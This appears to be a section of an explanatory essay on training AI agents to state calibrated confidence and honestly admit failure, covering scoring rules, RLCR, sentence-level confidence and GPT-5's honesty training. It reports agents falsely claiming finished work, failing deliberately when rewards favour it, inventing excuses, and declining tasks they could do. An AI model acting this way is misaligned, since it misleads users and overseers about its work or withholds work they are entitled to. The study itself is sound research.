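The reward is provably highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its real chance of being right. If that chance is p, an honest model's average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so a higher chance of success always earns more. The relative weight of the reward's two parts matters, as the table shows for an agent that states its chances honestly.

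| Real chance of success | Brier score alone | Success reward plus Brier score | Success reward plus double Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Fails deliberately and states 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the Brier score counts double, an agent with less than a 50% chance of success does better by failing on purpose. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has no limit on its penalties and can create the same incentive even when the developer adds a reward for success.

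### Models trained for calibration

Damani and colleagues used reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, which made many of the questions hard or impossible to answer from the text, somewhat like tasks with a missing tool. They trained another copy on mathematics and compared both with models rewarded only for correct answers.

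| Test | Accuracy: ordinary → RLCR | Calibration error: ordinary → RLCR | AUROC: ordinary → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with missing paragraphs | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Six unfamiliar tests, after training on the questions | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It also made the models better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, which Leng and colleagues' corrections did not reliably do. This is probably because RLCR compares the stated confidence with whether the answer was correct. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

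The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar tests, where the error was still large at 0.21. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. An agent that is well calibrated on the software tasks in its training could therefore still promise too much when a customer brings it an unusual system.

An agent's report usually contains several claims, and readers cannot tell from a single probability which are doubtful. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, trained models to put a confidence number from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a longer answer. A language model checked each sentence against reference documents, and the reward used a logarithmic score. On topics drawn from real chatbot conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model's average Brier score fell from 0.108 to 0.057. It fell by about half or more on two other sets that the training did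 not include.

The answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before. The scoring rule doesn't penalize a false sentence if the model marks it as doubtful, so a model could in principle write many false sentences with low confidence. Zhang and colleagues combined the rule with rewards for qualities such as informativeness and saw no sign of this behavior. In a report, an agent might rate its confidence in "I converted the files" at 10 and in "the database code works" at 3. To train an agent to do this, a developer would need to check each sentence against the agent's record and the finished software.

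Newer methods adjust the rewards further. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies tool-using agents, points out that RLCR gives a reward of zero to an answer with 0% confidence, whether it is right or wrong. The paper proposes a reward of at least 1 for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one. Hathidara's experiment suggests that rewarding calibration can work for agents too.

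These methods train the number a model states but may not change the text around it. An agent could put its chance of success at 60% and still tell the customer that the migration will go smoothly. Scoring each sentence reduces this risk, but a customer who reads only the summary might still get the wrong impression.

### Rewarding an honest admission

A developer can give an agent many impossible tasks to see whether it admits that it can't do them, while a city can't easily advertise an impossible bridge to see which firms decline to bid. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI trained the reasoning version of the model on tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks were too large or required hardware the model could not access. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or removed an image that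 the user was asking about.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses to coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses to questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions the model declined (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The improvement was greatest on tests that closely resembled the training. GPT-5 still answered almost half of the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, a public set of questions with false premises or missing information. In a sample representative of real use, an automated monitor of the models' reasoning flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5's. The two models also differ in other ways, so the new training may not account for all of the improvement.

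Later OpenAI models still overclaimed often on OverclaimBench. The three GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete, including 48.4% in which they falsely claimed a complete review.

To report the gap, these models would have had to admit that they had stopped early, not that a tool was broken. The comparison suggests that learning to admit one kind of failure doesn't reliably teach an agent to admit another. Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will be enough if the rest of training still rewards apparent success. They cite work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard safety training removed misaligned behavior in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones.

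OpenAI researchers have also tried rewarding *confessions*. The model completes its task and then writes a separate account of any shortcomings, which earns its own reward for honesty. If the two rewards are separate, admitting that it skipped a file doesn't lower the agent's task reward. Li and colleagues object that the method depends on a model recognizing and disclosing its own defects. It should therefore work better on failures the agent has noticed, such as a test it knowingly deleted, than on those it hasn't, such as a subagent's false summary that it believed.

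### The cost of too much caution

Rules that discourage low bids can also exclude good firms or raise prices. A small contractor may be unable to get a bond, and buyers pay more for certainty about the final price. Similarly, training that discourages overclaiming can produce an agent that declines work it could have done.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback for question answering. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with different combinations of rewards, using questions with missing source texts like those in the RLCR experiment.

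| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correct answers plus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correct answers plus double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Doubling the weight of the Brier score cut accuracy by more than half on hard questions, but by only about a sixth on easy ones. This matches the theory, in which a model gets a higher expected reward by failing deliberately when its chance of success is below 50%. Late in training with such badly weighted rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

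On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled weight cut accuracy from 39–53% to nearly zero. It did little harm on an easier set, even on the hardest questions, and Tan and colleagues don't fully explain why. Rewards that should never favor deliberate failure usually preserved accuracy, but one of them still lowered it from 53% to 33% on the easiest of the difficult problems. A sound incentive may not be enough if training is unstable or slow.

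Similar problems arise when a developer rewards admissions directly. With the rewards from the earlier example (1 for success, −1 for a detected failure and 0.3 for an admission), an agent facing a perfect grader earns more by declining whenever its chance of success is below 65%. An agent with a 60% chance would decline every time, so the customer would lose three successes in every five tasks. Raising the penalty for failure to 3 would raise that threshold to 82.5%. That may be right for software that handles customers' payments, but it would be too strict for a first draft that the customer plans to check.

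The incentive is worse if the grader never checks whether an admission is true. Declining takes no work, so an agent could collect the reward by saying that a tool is missing when it isn't. This would look modest but be as false as claiming to have finished. When Greenblatt's reviewers found gaps in agents' work, some agents made this kind of excuse by citing time constraints that didn't exist.

GPT-5's scores can't rule out that it sometimes declines tasks it could complete. The AbstentionBench result is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. The system card doesn't report how often GPT-5 declined tasks it could have completed.

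Developers could reduce the problem by training on pairs of tasks that differ only in whether they are feasible. Cheng and colleagues created infeasible tasks by removing a necessary tool from tasks that models had completed, so their method would make such pairs easy to build. Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing the original task or for declining the version without the tool, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always declines would average 0.5. An agent that declines only when the tool is missing, and completes 80% of the original tasks, would average 0.9. How often an agent declines the originals would also directly measure its false modesty.

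An agent's admission that a task is beyond its ability is harder to check when every tool is available. One failed attempt doesn't prove the agent right, since it might succeed on the next try. The developer would have to run the agent on the task many times, as Suvarna and colleagues did with 32 attempts per task, and reward the admission only if the success rate was low. This is expensive for tasks that take hours, so developers may be tempted to accept such admissions unchecked.
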